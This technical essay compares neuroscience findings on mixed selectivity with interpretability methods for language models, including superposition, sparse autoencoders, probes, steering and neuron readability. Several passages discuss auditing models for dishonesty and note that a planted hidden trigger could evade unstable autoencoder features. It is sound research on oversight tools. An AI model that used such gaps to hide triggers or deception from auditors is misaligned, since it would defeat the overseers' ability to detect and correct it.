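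The dimensionality of the neural activity fell on recall trials in which the monkeys made mistakes. A decoder could still identify the pictures on those trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the cells' responses. This suggests that the monkeys needed that part to choose correctly, but the evidence is correlational because nobody removed it to see whether errors followed. A lapse of attention might have both weakened it and caused the mistakes.

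Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether nonlinear mixed selectivity falls on error trials. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to turn left or right according to the exclusive-or of two cues, which is almost the same task as the worked example. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or on error trials. The mice completed those trials at about the usual speed, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found no fall in monkey prefrontal cortex. The F-score for the interaction between variables averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. An F-score of about 1 is expected when there is no interaction, so the average cell had little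 nonlinear selectivity to lose, and this is weak evidence against the 2013 result.

Mixed cells can also be useful for reasons unrelated to any rule. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* shows that encoding combinations of features protects information against noise, and tests the idea on monkey parietal cells that encode two features the animal never had to combine for its task. A cell's response to a combination therefore does not prove that anything downstream uses the combination.

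### When a high-dimensional code fails to generalise

High dimensionality can make a readout fail in conditions it wasn't trained on. Suppose each of four cells fires for exactly one combination of A and B. A linear readout of these cells can produce all 16 labellings. But if it is trained to detect A using only trials without B, it puts all its weight on two cells that never fire when B is present, so it performs at chance on trials with B. With the three cells in the table, a readout trained without B relies on the A cell, which works just as well when B is present.

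Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) looked for this second kind of arrangement in monkeys whose task had two hidden contexts, each with its own rules. They trained a decoder on some conditions and tested it on others. Walters (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, summarises the finding that the brain encodes task variables in an abstract format that promotes generalisation. A decoder could also read many other labellings of the conditions from the same activity. Nonlinear mixing and abstraction can therefore coexist, provided that the nonlinear part does not obscure the directions for the separate variables.

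The same test would improve the probes that auditors use. When activity is high-dimensional, a linear probe can succeed on almost any labelling of the conditions, including one that the network never uses. Testing the probe on new examples from the same conditions won't expose this problem. An auditor who trains a probe for dishonesty on questions about geography should also test it on questions about medicine. If it succeeds there, that is evidence that the direction it found generalises, though only an intervention can show that the model uses the direction.

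### The population doctrine

Because single cells are so hard to label, an obvious alternative is to study them as a population. Saxena and Cunningham, in *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), argue that the population is the essential unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden extend the idea to cognition in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience* (2021). On this view, a variable such as "recall trial" is a direction in a space where each cell's activity is one axis. Several directions together span a subspace, and the brain can keep two signals apart by placing them in different subspaces.

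In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (2014), Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats and found that the same network used different dimensions when the animals were deciding than when they were moving. In 2025, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues modelled cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys as tuned to a shared population state that changes as the animal makes a choice. Cells that respond very differently can therefore reflect the same underlying process.

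In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues compared directions with single neurons in an image-recognition network. They scored each neuron and direction by how similar its five most activating images were to each other. Directions found by K-means, a clustering algorithm, scored higher than the 256 neurons in the same layer, and the result largely held in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. The comparison somewhat favours directions, because K-means starts by grouping images that produce similar activity.

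Describing a population by its geometry can also hide what its cells do. *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* describes simulated groups of 300 cells that combined a reach direction with the motion of a target. The population's geometry resembled that of the real recordings when target motion scaled each cell's response up or down, and also when the population mixed this rule with two others. An auditor who has found a clear direction in a model may likewise not know which computation produced it.

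### Do the cells come in types?

Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* that whether a cell is mixed is a separate question from whether its population has types. A population is categorical if its cells fall into distinct types, and category-free if their preferences vary without gaps. If half the cells respond to A + B and the other half to A − B, every cell is mixed, but the population has two types. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, treat mixed selectivity as possible in both kinds of population.

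Researchers can look for types of neurons by plotting each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its sensitivities to the task variables. Distinct types should appear as clusters. Raposo and colleagues found no clusters in the rat parietal cortex, where sensitivities seemed to be distributed randomly across neurons. Any division of those neurons into groups would then be arbitrary, because the boundaries would separate neurons with similar sensitivities.

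In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in weighing rewards. The rats did a task that combined perceptual judgements with rewards of different value. A clustering algorithm sorted the cells into groups without using the researchers' model of decision-making, yet each group's responses matched one variable in that model, such as confidence in the decision. Cells that send their output to the striatum, which helps to select actions, carried a sustained signal of a single variable, the integrated value of the option. This is the most persuasive part of the study because the group is defined by its wiring and so cannot be an artefact of clustering.

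Other recordings from the same area differ on whether cells fall into distinct categories. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* describes a different rat task, in which two ways of summarising the cells' responses each gave five clusters. Onken and colleagues also found categorical coding in primates. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, however, the sensitivities had the bell-shaped distribution that random assignment would produce, and cells encoded several variables about as often as chance predicts.

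Larger datasets have not settled the dispute. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju et al., 2022) analysed 20,000 cells in a frontal area that mice use to plan movements. Distinct populations coded the stimulus, the choice and the action, and the same response profiles recurred from mouse to mouse. The thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, sent input to all of these populations, but more strongly to some than others.

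In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (preprint 2024, Nature 2026), Posani, Wang and colleagues compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task, in which mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. Using more than 14,000 recorded units, they found clusters of similar cells in primary sensory areas but almost nowhere else. Cells within a region varied, but they still resembled each other enough to reveal which region they came from.

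Posani and colleagues also computed the shattering dimensionality, a measure of how well linear classifiers can separate the activity patterns under different labellings. It was near its maximum in all regions, including the sensory areas that did have clusters, so we cannot infer from good separability whether a population has types. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes the less selective regions as the ones with high-dimensional representations. This seems to conflict with the shattering result, but dimensionality has no single definition, as a later essay in The Transmitter explains, and the same activity can be high-dimensional by one measure and low-dimensional by another.

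Differences in method may account for some of the disagreement. Liam Paninski, who worked on the 43-region study, told The Transmitter that lowering a single electrode into the brain can miss quiet cells with broad responses, which would make specialists seem more common than they are. Hirokawa and colleagues also designed their task to cover many decision variables, while the wheel-turning task gives cells fewer ways to differ. A decisive experiment would record the same cells in a simple task and a complex one, and check whether clusters appear only in the complex one.

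### Which tasks need subpopulations

In an artificial network, a researcher knows every connection and can test whether the types matter. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on tasks from neuroscience to reverse engineer how population structure enables computation (Márton, Zhou and Rajan, 2022). The networks could do several of the tasks with a single, randomly mixed population, but they needed distinct subpopulations for tasks with flexible rules, in which the same input calls for different responses in different contexts. In the networks trained on these tasks, the context changed how strongly each subpopulation responded, and so changed which input drove the output.

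Mathematical results on a simplified class of networks support this division. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2021) study networks whose connectivity matrix has a low rank R, so that R variables describe the collective activity. Having only one population severely restricts how those variables can change over time, but with enough populations the network can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system. Adding groups can therefore make new computations possible without adding directions.

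Later models also developed types of unit. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* describes a network that was trained to select the relevant sound according to context and developed a non-random population structure that its designers had not built in. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, all 20 separately trained networks developed the same three kinds of unit, for the value on offer, the value chosen and the choice itself. Such repeatability would be useful to an auditor, but these networks learned only a few narrow tasks. A language model trained on all kinds of text has far more variables to combine, so its units may not fall into such clear groups.

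### Groups against directions

Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, treat geometry and modularity as two kinds of structure that a network can have at once. The worked example has both, because the exclusive-or is a direction with weights (1, 1, −2) that exists only because one of the three cells responds nonlinearly. An auditor could find the direction with a probe or the AB cell by studying cells, but would need both to explain how the network computes the rule.

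The prefrontal evidence is therefore a good argument against relying on single-cell labels, but a much weaker one against relying on groups. If cells mix variables without falling into types, a direction may draw a little on thousands of cells, and a short list of those cells will leave most of it out. If cells do come in types, the same direction may reduce to a few groups. High dimensionality is compatible with both possibilities. Most of these brain studies only recorded activity, so they cannot show which cells or directions the animal needed. The pattern-completion experiments in visual cortex did change the activity of chosen cells.

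Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of unit. An earlier study by Livi and colleagues found that different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables, but it assumed that each cell encodes only one. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, let each cell encode several variables and found the same organisation across layers. An auditor who is unsure which unit to use can also run the analysis both ways, and give more weight to findings that hold in both.

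Even a real group of neurons may not have a fixed label. *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (Life Science Network, 2026) describes an experiment, reported by Osako and colleagues in August 2026, in which mice compared two tones. One cluster of prefrontal cells held the memory of the first tone until the second arrived, and then held the plan for the animal's response. Someone who sampled only the delay between the tones would call the cluster a tone memory, which would be wrong after the second tone. "Holds whatever the animal needs next" is a better label, but it names an operation instead of a concept. A probe trained to detect the tone would miss the response plan.

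## Superposition and the directions learned by sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in language models can be as hard to label as neurons in the prefrontal cortex. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no short label covers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already explained how such neurons could arise even in a network where each feature has a single clear meaning. If this explanation is right, auditors should look for the directions that represent features instead of reading neurons one at a time.

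### Three features in two dimensions

The toy model compresses a list of features x into a smaller vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a constant offset, zero in this example. With three equally important and equally rare features and only two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

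W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two of these three directions is −½, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength.

| Features active at strength 1 | h | Reading before ReLU | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
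| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two equally strong features are active, both come out at half strength. A weak feature can disappear. If the first has strength 1 and the second 0.4, the second comes out as 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. Three equally strong features cancel, so the output is the same as when no feature is active.

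Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The triangle's expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing p for the third has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle's error is lower whenever p is below one third, and about 65 times lower at p = 0.01. The nonlinearity is essential, since Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

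Each feature has a single fixed direction, but the two coordinates of h would both be confusing if studied separately. The first is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, and the second responds to two features with opposite signs.

Elhage and colleagues also trained larger toy models, with 400 features in 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, these models stored two features per dimension, in opposite directions along the same line. They warn that some of this geometry may be specific to toy models, and that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

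Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though a single neuron has no room for overlapping directions and there is no cleaner direction to find.

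### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In the toy model, the experimenter knows W. In a real model nobody does, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to estimate the directions from activations alone. Bricken and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder of one layer each:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Here x is an activation vector from the model, and each entry of f(x) is the strength of one dictionary feature. The columns of W_d are the features' directions, all of length 1, and the two b terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

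L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most entries of f(x) to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the directions were not fixed at length 1, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Many later SAEs replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero.

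In the 2023 experiment, researchers applied this to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They found features that were more specific than any neuron and had predictable effects on the model's output. This result persuaded many researchers to adopt SAEs, though a one-layer model is much simpler than the models auditors care about.

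Two design choices still matter for audits. The researchers chose a weak algorithm because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot access. They also used a loss that does not depend on the model's output. A feature's effect on the output is therefore an independent check on whether the feature is meaningful, but training also gives no preference to directions that the model uses.

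### What a larger dictionary does to a feature

The triangle shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still return the wrong features. Suppose that features have strength 0 or 1 and that at most two are active. An ideal dictionary would have three entries, W₁, W₂ and W₃, but no encoder of the form above can use them correctly. The first entry should output 1 whenever the first feature is active, whether alone, with the second or with the third. Its encoder weights must therefore give zero on both W₂ and W₃. Since W₁ = −W₂ − W₃, they also give zero on W₁. The offset must then be 1, so the entry outputs 1 even when only the second feature is active.

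A dictionary with six entries avoids this problem. It has one entry for each feature and one for each sum of two features, which gives six directions 60 degrees apart, all of length 1. If each entry's encoder weights are twice its direction and its offset is −1, every possible input activates exactly one entry, at strength 1. Reconstruction is perfect, and the penalty is lower than for any code that reports a pair as two active features. But no single entry now means "the first feature is present". One entry is active when that feature appears alone, and two others when it appears with one of the other features, so an auditor who monitors only one of these entries will miss the other two cases.

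Real dictionaries have related problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes earlier findings of feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small SAE can become several more specific ones in a larger SAE. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "starts with the letter L" stops firing on a word like "lion" because that word has its own feature. The general feature's label looks right on nearly every example, and the exceptions are hard to find unless one already suspects them.

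Feature splitting is not always a fault, because a concept can be useful at several levels of detail and a larger dictionary may describe it more finely. But splitting means that the number of features in a model is undefined until someone chooses a dictionary size.

### Comparing directions with neurons

The 2023 claim that dictionary features are easier to interpret than neurons was based on one author's ratings of 162 features and neurons. Larger comparisons since then have used image-recognition networks, where volunteers can judge pictures without special training.

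*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Accounting for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer took 42 components or 2,782 neurons. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. Dey and colleagues also asked 22 volunteers to pick which of two visualisations showed images in order along a component or neuron, rather than shuffled. On average, the volunteers did better with components in every layer.

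The user study is more informative than the variance figures, because principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variance, so neurons could at best have matched them. Principal components also can't separate features in superposition, because they must be at right angles and there are never more of them than dimensions. In the triangle example, activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, so principal component analysis would return two arbitrary axes and miss all three features.

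In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with 481 recruits and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new images. The participant chose the new image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. The units were neurons for some participants and entries of a learned dictionary for others.

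| Network and contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, least activating images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar subject matter | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar subject matter | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Changing the contrasting images mostly removed a shortcut. If all the activating images show fish and all the others show dogs, a participant can answer correctly without noticing what the unit responds to. After the change, the dictionary's advantage on ResNet50 nearly doubled. The advantage was also larger in deeper layers. The two networks' neurons were about equally readable, but ResNet50's dictionary entries were clearly more readable than the other network's, so even a ranking of models can depend on the unit.

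However, the way Colin and colleagues built the dictionaries favoured the entries over the neurons. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. This procedure looks for the dominant pattern among those images, so the result is unsurprisingly more uniform than the full set. The researchers leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations out of positive parts only, instead of SAEs, partly because SAE training is so sensitive to its settings. Participants also did fairly well with the neurons, identifying their pattern on more than three quarters of trials.

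### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

The entries an SAE learns depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights, which should hardly matter if the SAE were discovering the model's own features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the same activations in the same order, then matched their entries one to one. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles). For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of entries were shared. The figure was 42% for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model.

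Even across nine runs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, but an auditor who had used a different seed would have missed it.

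How much SAEs disagree depends on how they are trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty on total strength, found that more than 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose confirm that SAEs trained with this penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, and that agreement rises with longer training and falls as the dictionary grows. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

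Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. Most entries recurred in nearly all runs or in almost none, with an average recurrence of about 75%. Removing stable entries from the reconstruction harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four unstable entries for every stable one to allow for the unstable entries firing less often. A new dictionary built from stable entries pooled from several runs reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

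This is reassuring about a model's everyday behaviour but less so about rare behaviour. Unstable entries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable entries and 11.3% of stable ones. A hidden trigger planted in a model could well be a rare string of characters. It would hardly affect an average over ordinary text, and an unstable entry might detect it in one run and miss it in the next.

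Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable entries from different seeds occupy much the same part of activation space, although the individual directions differ. The SAEs seem to represent a shared region with different axes. Measured by effective rank, this region takes up about 60% of the space's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable entries. That is too large to label usefully as a whole, so an auditor would still need a way to divide it.

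### Good scores from random networks and random directions

Researchers usually judge SAE features automatically. One language model writes a description of what activates a feature, and then a model uses the description to predict where the feature activates in new text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on SAEs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on SAEs for copies of those models with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest.

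A random network has learned nothing, so its features probably describe the text. Any given word or topic appears in only a small share of text, and a random network preserves some of that sparse structure in its activations. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. The SAE may be describing both networks accurately. The problem is the score, which rates a feature that fires on the word *bank* as highly as one for a concept the model had to learn. An auditor could run the same SAE on a randomised copy of the model and discount the kinds of feature that appear in both.

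Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, an SAE design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a similar design called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it still accounted for about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

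They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These crippled versions should have done much worse:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

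SAE directions could still be meaningful despite this comparison. One of the partly random versions let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room to learn a good deal. A dictionary with 32 times as many directions as dimensions will also contain something close to useful by chance. But if mostly random directions support edits just as well, as in the last row, then passing a causal test doesn't validate a dictionary, because successful edits are no evidence that training found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks.

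### Directions that steer without being used

Interventions are supposed to separate information that a model uses from information that it merely contains, but they can fail when the direction is chosen freely. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (a, b). The first is 1 on medical texts and −1 on all others, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on every text, and its value is added to the model's tendency to refuse a request. Whether a text is medical therefore has no effect on this model's refusals.

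Used as a probe, the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 perfectly separates medical texts from others. Steering with it also appears to work, because adding (1, 1) to any activation raises refusal by 1. Removing the direction from a medical text changes (1, 0) to (½, −½), which lowers refusal by ½. Giving a non-medical text a medical text's score along u changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises refusal by 1. The results of the probe and all three interventions wrongly suggest that a "medicine" direction controls refusal.

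The direction works because it combines neuron a, which carries the information but doesn't affect the output, with neuron b, which would affect the output if it were active but is always 0. Intervening on each neuron separately would expose the mistake, because neither setting a to zero nor replacing b with its value from another text changes the output. Another safeguard is to check whether an intervention produces activations that occur on real text. In this model, b is never 1 or −½ unless an experimenter sets it to that value. Zeroing a neuron can also produce unnatural activations, but changing one neuron can't carry information over to another in the same layer.

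### Curved concepts and on-off regions

Some concepts may not be straight lines through activation space, although the argument so far has assumed that they are. For example, a model might store the twelve months as points on a circle, with December next to January. The circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction describes it. Adding the vector for March to an activation for September, on the opposite side, would give the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. To turn September into March, one would have to rotate the activation.

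*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains how an SAE can represent such curved shapes, which mathematicians call manifolds. It can do so globally, with a small group of entries that together span the whole shape, or locally, with many entries that each cover one stretch of it. For the months, three directions 120 degrees apart would span the circle's plane, while a local dictionary might have one entry per month. The local version resembles the orientation-tuned cells in mouse visual cortex, each of which responds best to one angle in a continuous range. An auditor who read the entries one by one would not learn in either case that the months form a circle. Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend searching for coherent groups of entries.

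Curved concepts would also help to explain why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree. The three directions that span the circle's plane could start at any angle. If one SAE's triangle is rotated by 60 degrees relative to another's, the nearest entries have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and count as different features, though both sets span the same plane. This fits the shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that real concepts are curved, because several straight features that often occur together could produce the same ambiguity.

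Black, Sharkey and colleagues object to directions for another reason. A ReLU network's output is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. The patterns of on and off neurons therefore divide activation space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, with one linear function in each. A direction can have different effects in different regions, so doubling a steering vector may not double its effect.

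In the triangle, the three readings divide the plane into six wedges of 60 degrees. When the first two features are equally active, h falls in the wedge where only their readings are positive. The on-off pattern then identifies both features, even though each reading is only half its proper strength. When their strengths are 1 and 0.4, however, h falls in the wedge where only the first feature's reading is positive, so the pattern misses the second. On-off patterns therefore lose some information that h still contains.

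Regions are also hard to use. A layer with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, far too many to label, so an auditor would have to group similar ones and justify the grouping. The gated neurons of current models also change smoothly, which blurs the boundaries between regions. The polytope account is more useful as a warning about steering far from ordinary activations than as a source of units to audit.

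### What an arbitrary direction buys and what it costs

An auditor can use a direction to track a concept such as dishonesty even if no single neuron represents it. A direction can be any weighted combination of activations, so it can produce one score for a concept spread thinly over thousands of neurons. Directions are also the only unit of the three that makes sense in the residual stream.

Directions are easy to overfit because an auditor can choose any direction in the activation space. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, even a random one. A single neuron is much harder to overfit, since an auditor can choose which neuron to look at and where to put the cut-off, but can't adjust what the neuron computes.

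A direction also has no necessary tie to any component of the model, so a label such as "dishonesty" on a vector u doesn't identify which weights an engineer should change. The weights can supply part of the answer, because what an MLP block adds along u is a sum over its neurons:

u · MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ(u · vᵢ).

Each term is one neuron's activation multiplied by the overlap between its output vector and u. If a few terms make up most of the sum, the auditor can describe the direction as a short list of neurons and remove them one at a time or together. But in 4,096 dimensions, even two random vectors of length 1 typically have an overlap of about 1/64, so almost all of the 14,336 neurons in a layer contribute a little to any direction. The number of terms an auditor can safely ignore depends on the direction and the model.

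## Reading single neurons in Qwen and Llama models

Breaking a direction down into the neurons that contribute to it helps an auditor only if those neurons are readable. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped create the consensus that neurons are not readable, but he rejected it in an informal essay in October 2026. Two technical studies followed in November, one from Goodfire on a Qwen model and one from Anthropic on Llama-3.1-8B. Both found neurons more readable than earlier work had suggested, though they tested different things.

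### The cat-and-car neuron and the car in the dog neurons

Much of the original evidence for polysemantic neurons came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its most famous neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If that is right, a V shape in a picture of something else should also activate the neuron. The neuron would then be readable, but an auditor could not use it alone to determine whether the network had recognised a cat or a car.

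The other famous example was a circuit, a set of neurons and the connections between them. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign of superposition, meaning that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

Suppose a picture of a dog raises one of four dog neurons to 1, while a picture of a car raises all four to 0.5. A later neuron that sums them gets 1 for the dog and 2 for the car, so with a threshold of 1.5 it would detect cars. Storing the car this way is useful only if some later neuron uses the combination. Cammarata now reports that none does, and interprets the connections as ordinary generalisation. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

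The missing reader is good evidence against this example but weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the toy models show that training can produce it. No second example has been found, possibly because few people kept looking after the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

A comparison between whole networks tests the hypothesis more directly. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later design changes that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, and these concepts split into more specific ones in larger versions.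 If lack of room causes superposition, the smaller versions should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

This suggests the layer was unreadable because of a fault in one old design. But an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model, so the result does not settle what happens in Qwen or Llama.

### Recursive generalisation

Some neurons in modern language models still respond to inputs that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to a wider range of inputs in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well call it polysemantic.

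Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about training. Under superposition, a network can combine features in many almost equally good ways, so the features that share a neuron need not be related. Under recursive generalisation, saved copies of the model from earlier in training should contain the intermediate steps. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, tracked the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they expanded to respond to features related to the ones they already detected.

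A determined observer can find some link between almost any two topics, so "adjacent" is a risky standard. A blind test could help by showing judges pairs of inputs that activate the same neuron, mixed with pairs from different neurons, and asking which pairs are related. If the judges did little better than chance, the observer would have imagined most of the links.

If a neuron's secondary uses grow out of its main one, an auditor can use a good label for the main use to narrow the search for the others. If the combinations are arbitrary, any neuron in the model could have a second use that an auditor couldn't guess from its label. Even under Cammarata's account, a label based on the strongest examples can miss a use that is several steps removed from the main one.

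### What the 90% estimate counts

Earlier attempts to interpret neurons in language models had little success. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That same year, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

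Cammarata's new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Because gated neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

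The figure depends heavily on the activation cut-off an auditor chooses, because lowering it makes a neuron seem to have more functions. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Errors in the tools can have the same effect. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activity came just before the word "boat", but the tool analyzed only the preceding text, so it did not detect the connection.

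Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is only a rough guide. It also measures something different from the older figures. Someone who has studied a neuron closely may judge that it has one main job, even if an automatic description predicts its activity poorly. So the rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects new standards as well as better tools and newer models.

### Removing weak activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

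Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, tested the claim more precisely in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

On each token, the experimenters kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts (320 out of 4,096, according to inneratom-ai) and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This means that few neurons matter on any one token, not that 92% of them are useless, since the neurons kept differ from one token to the next.

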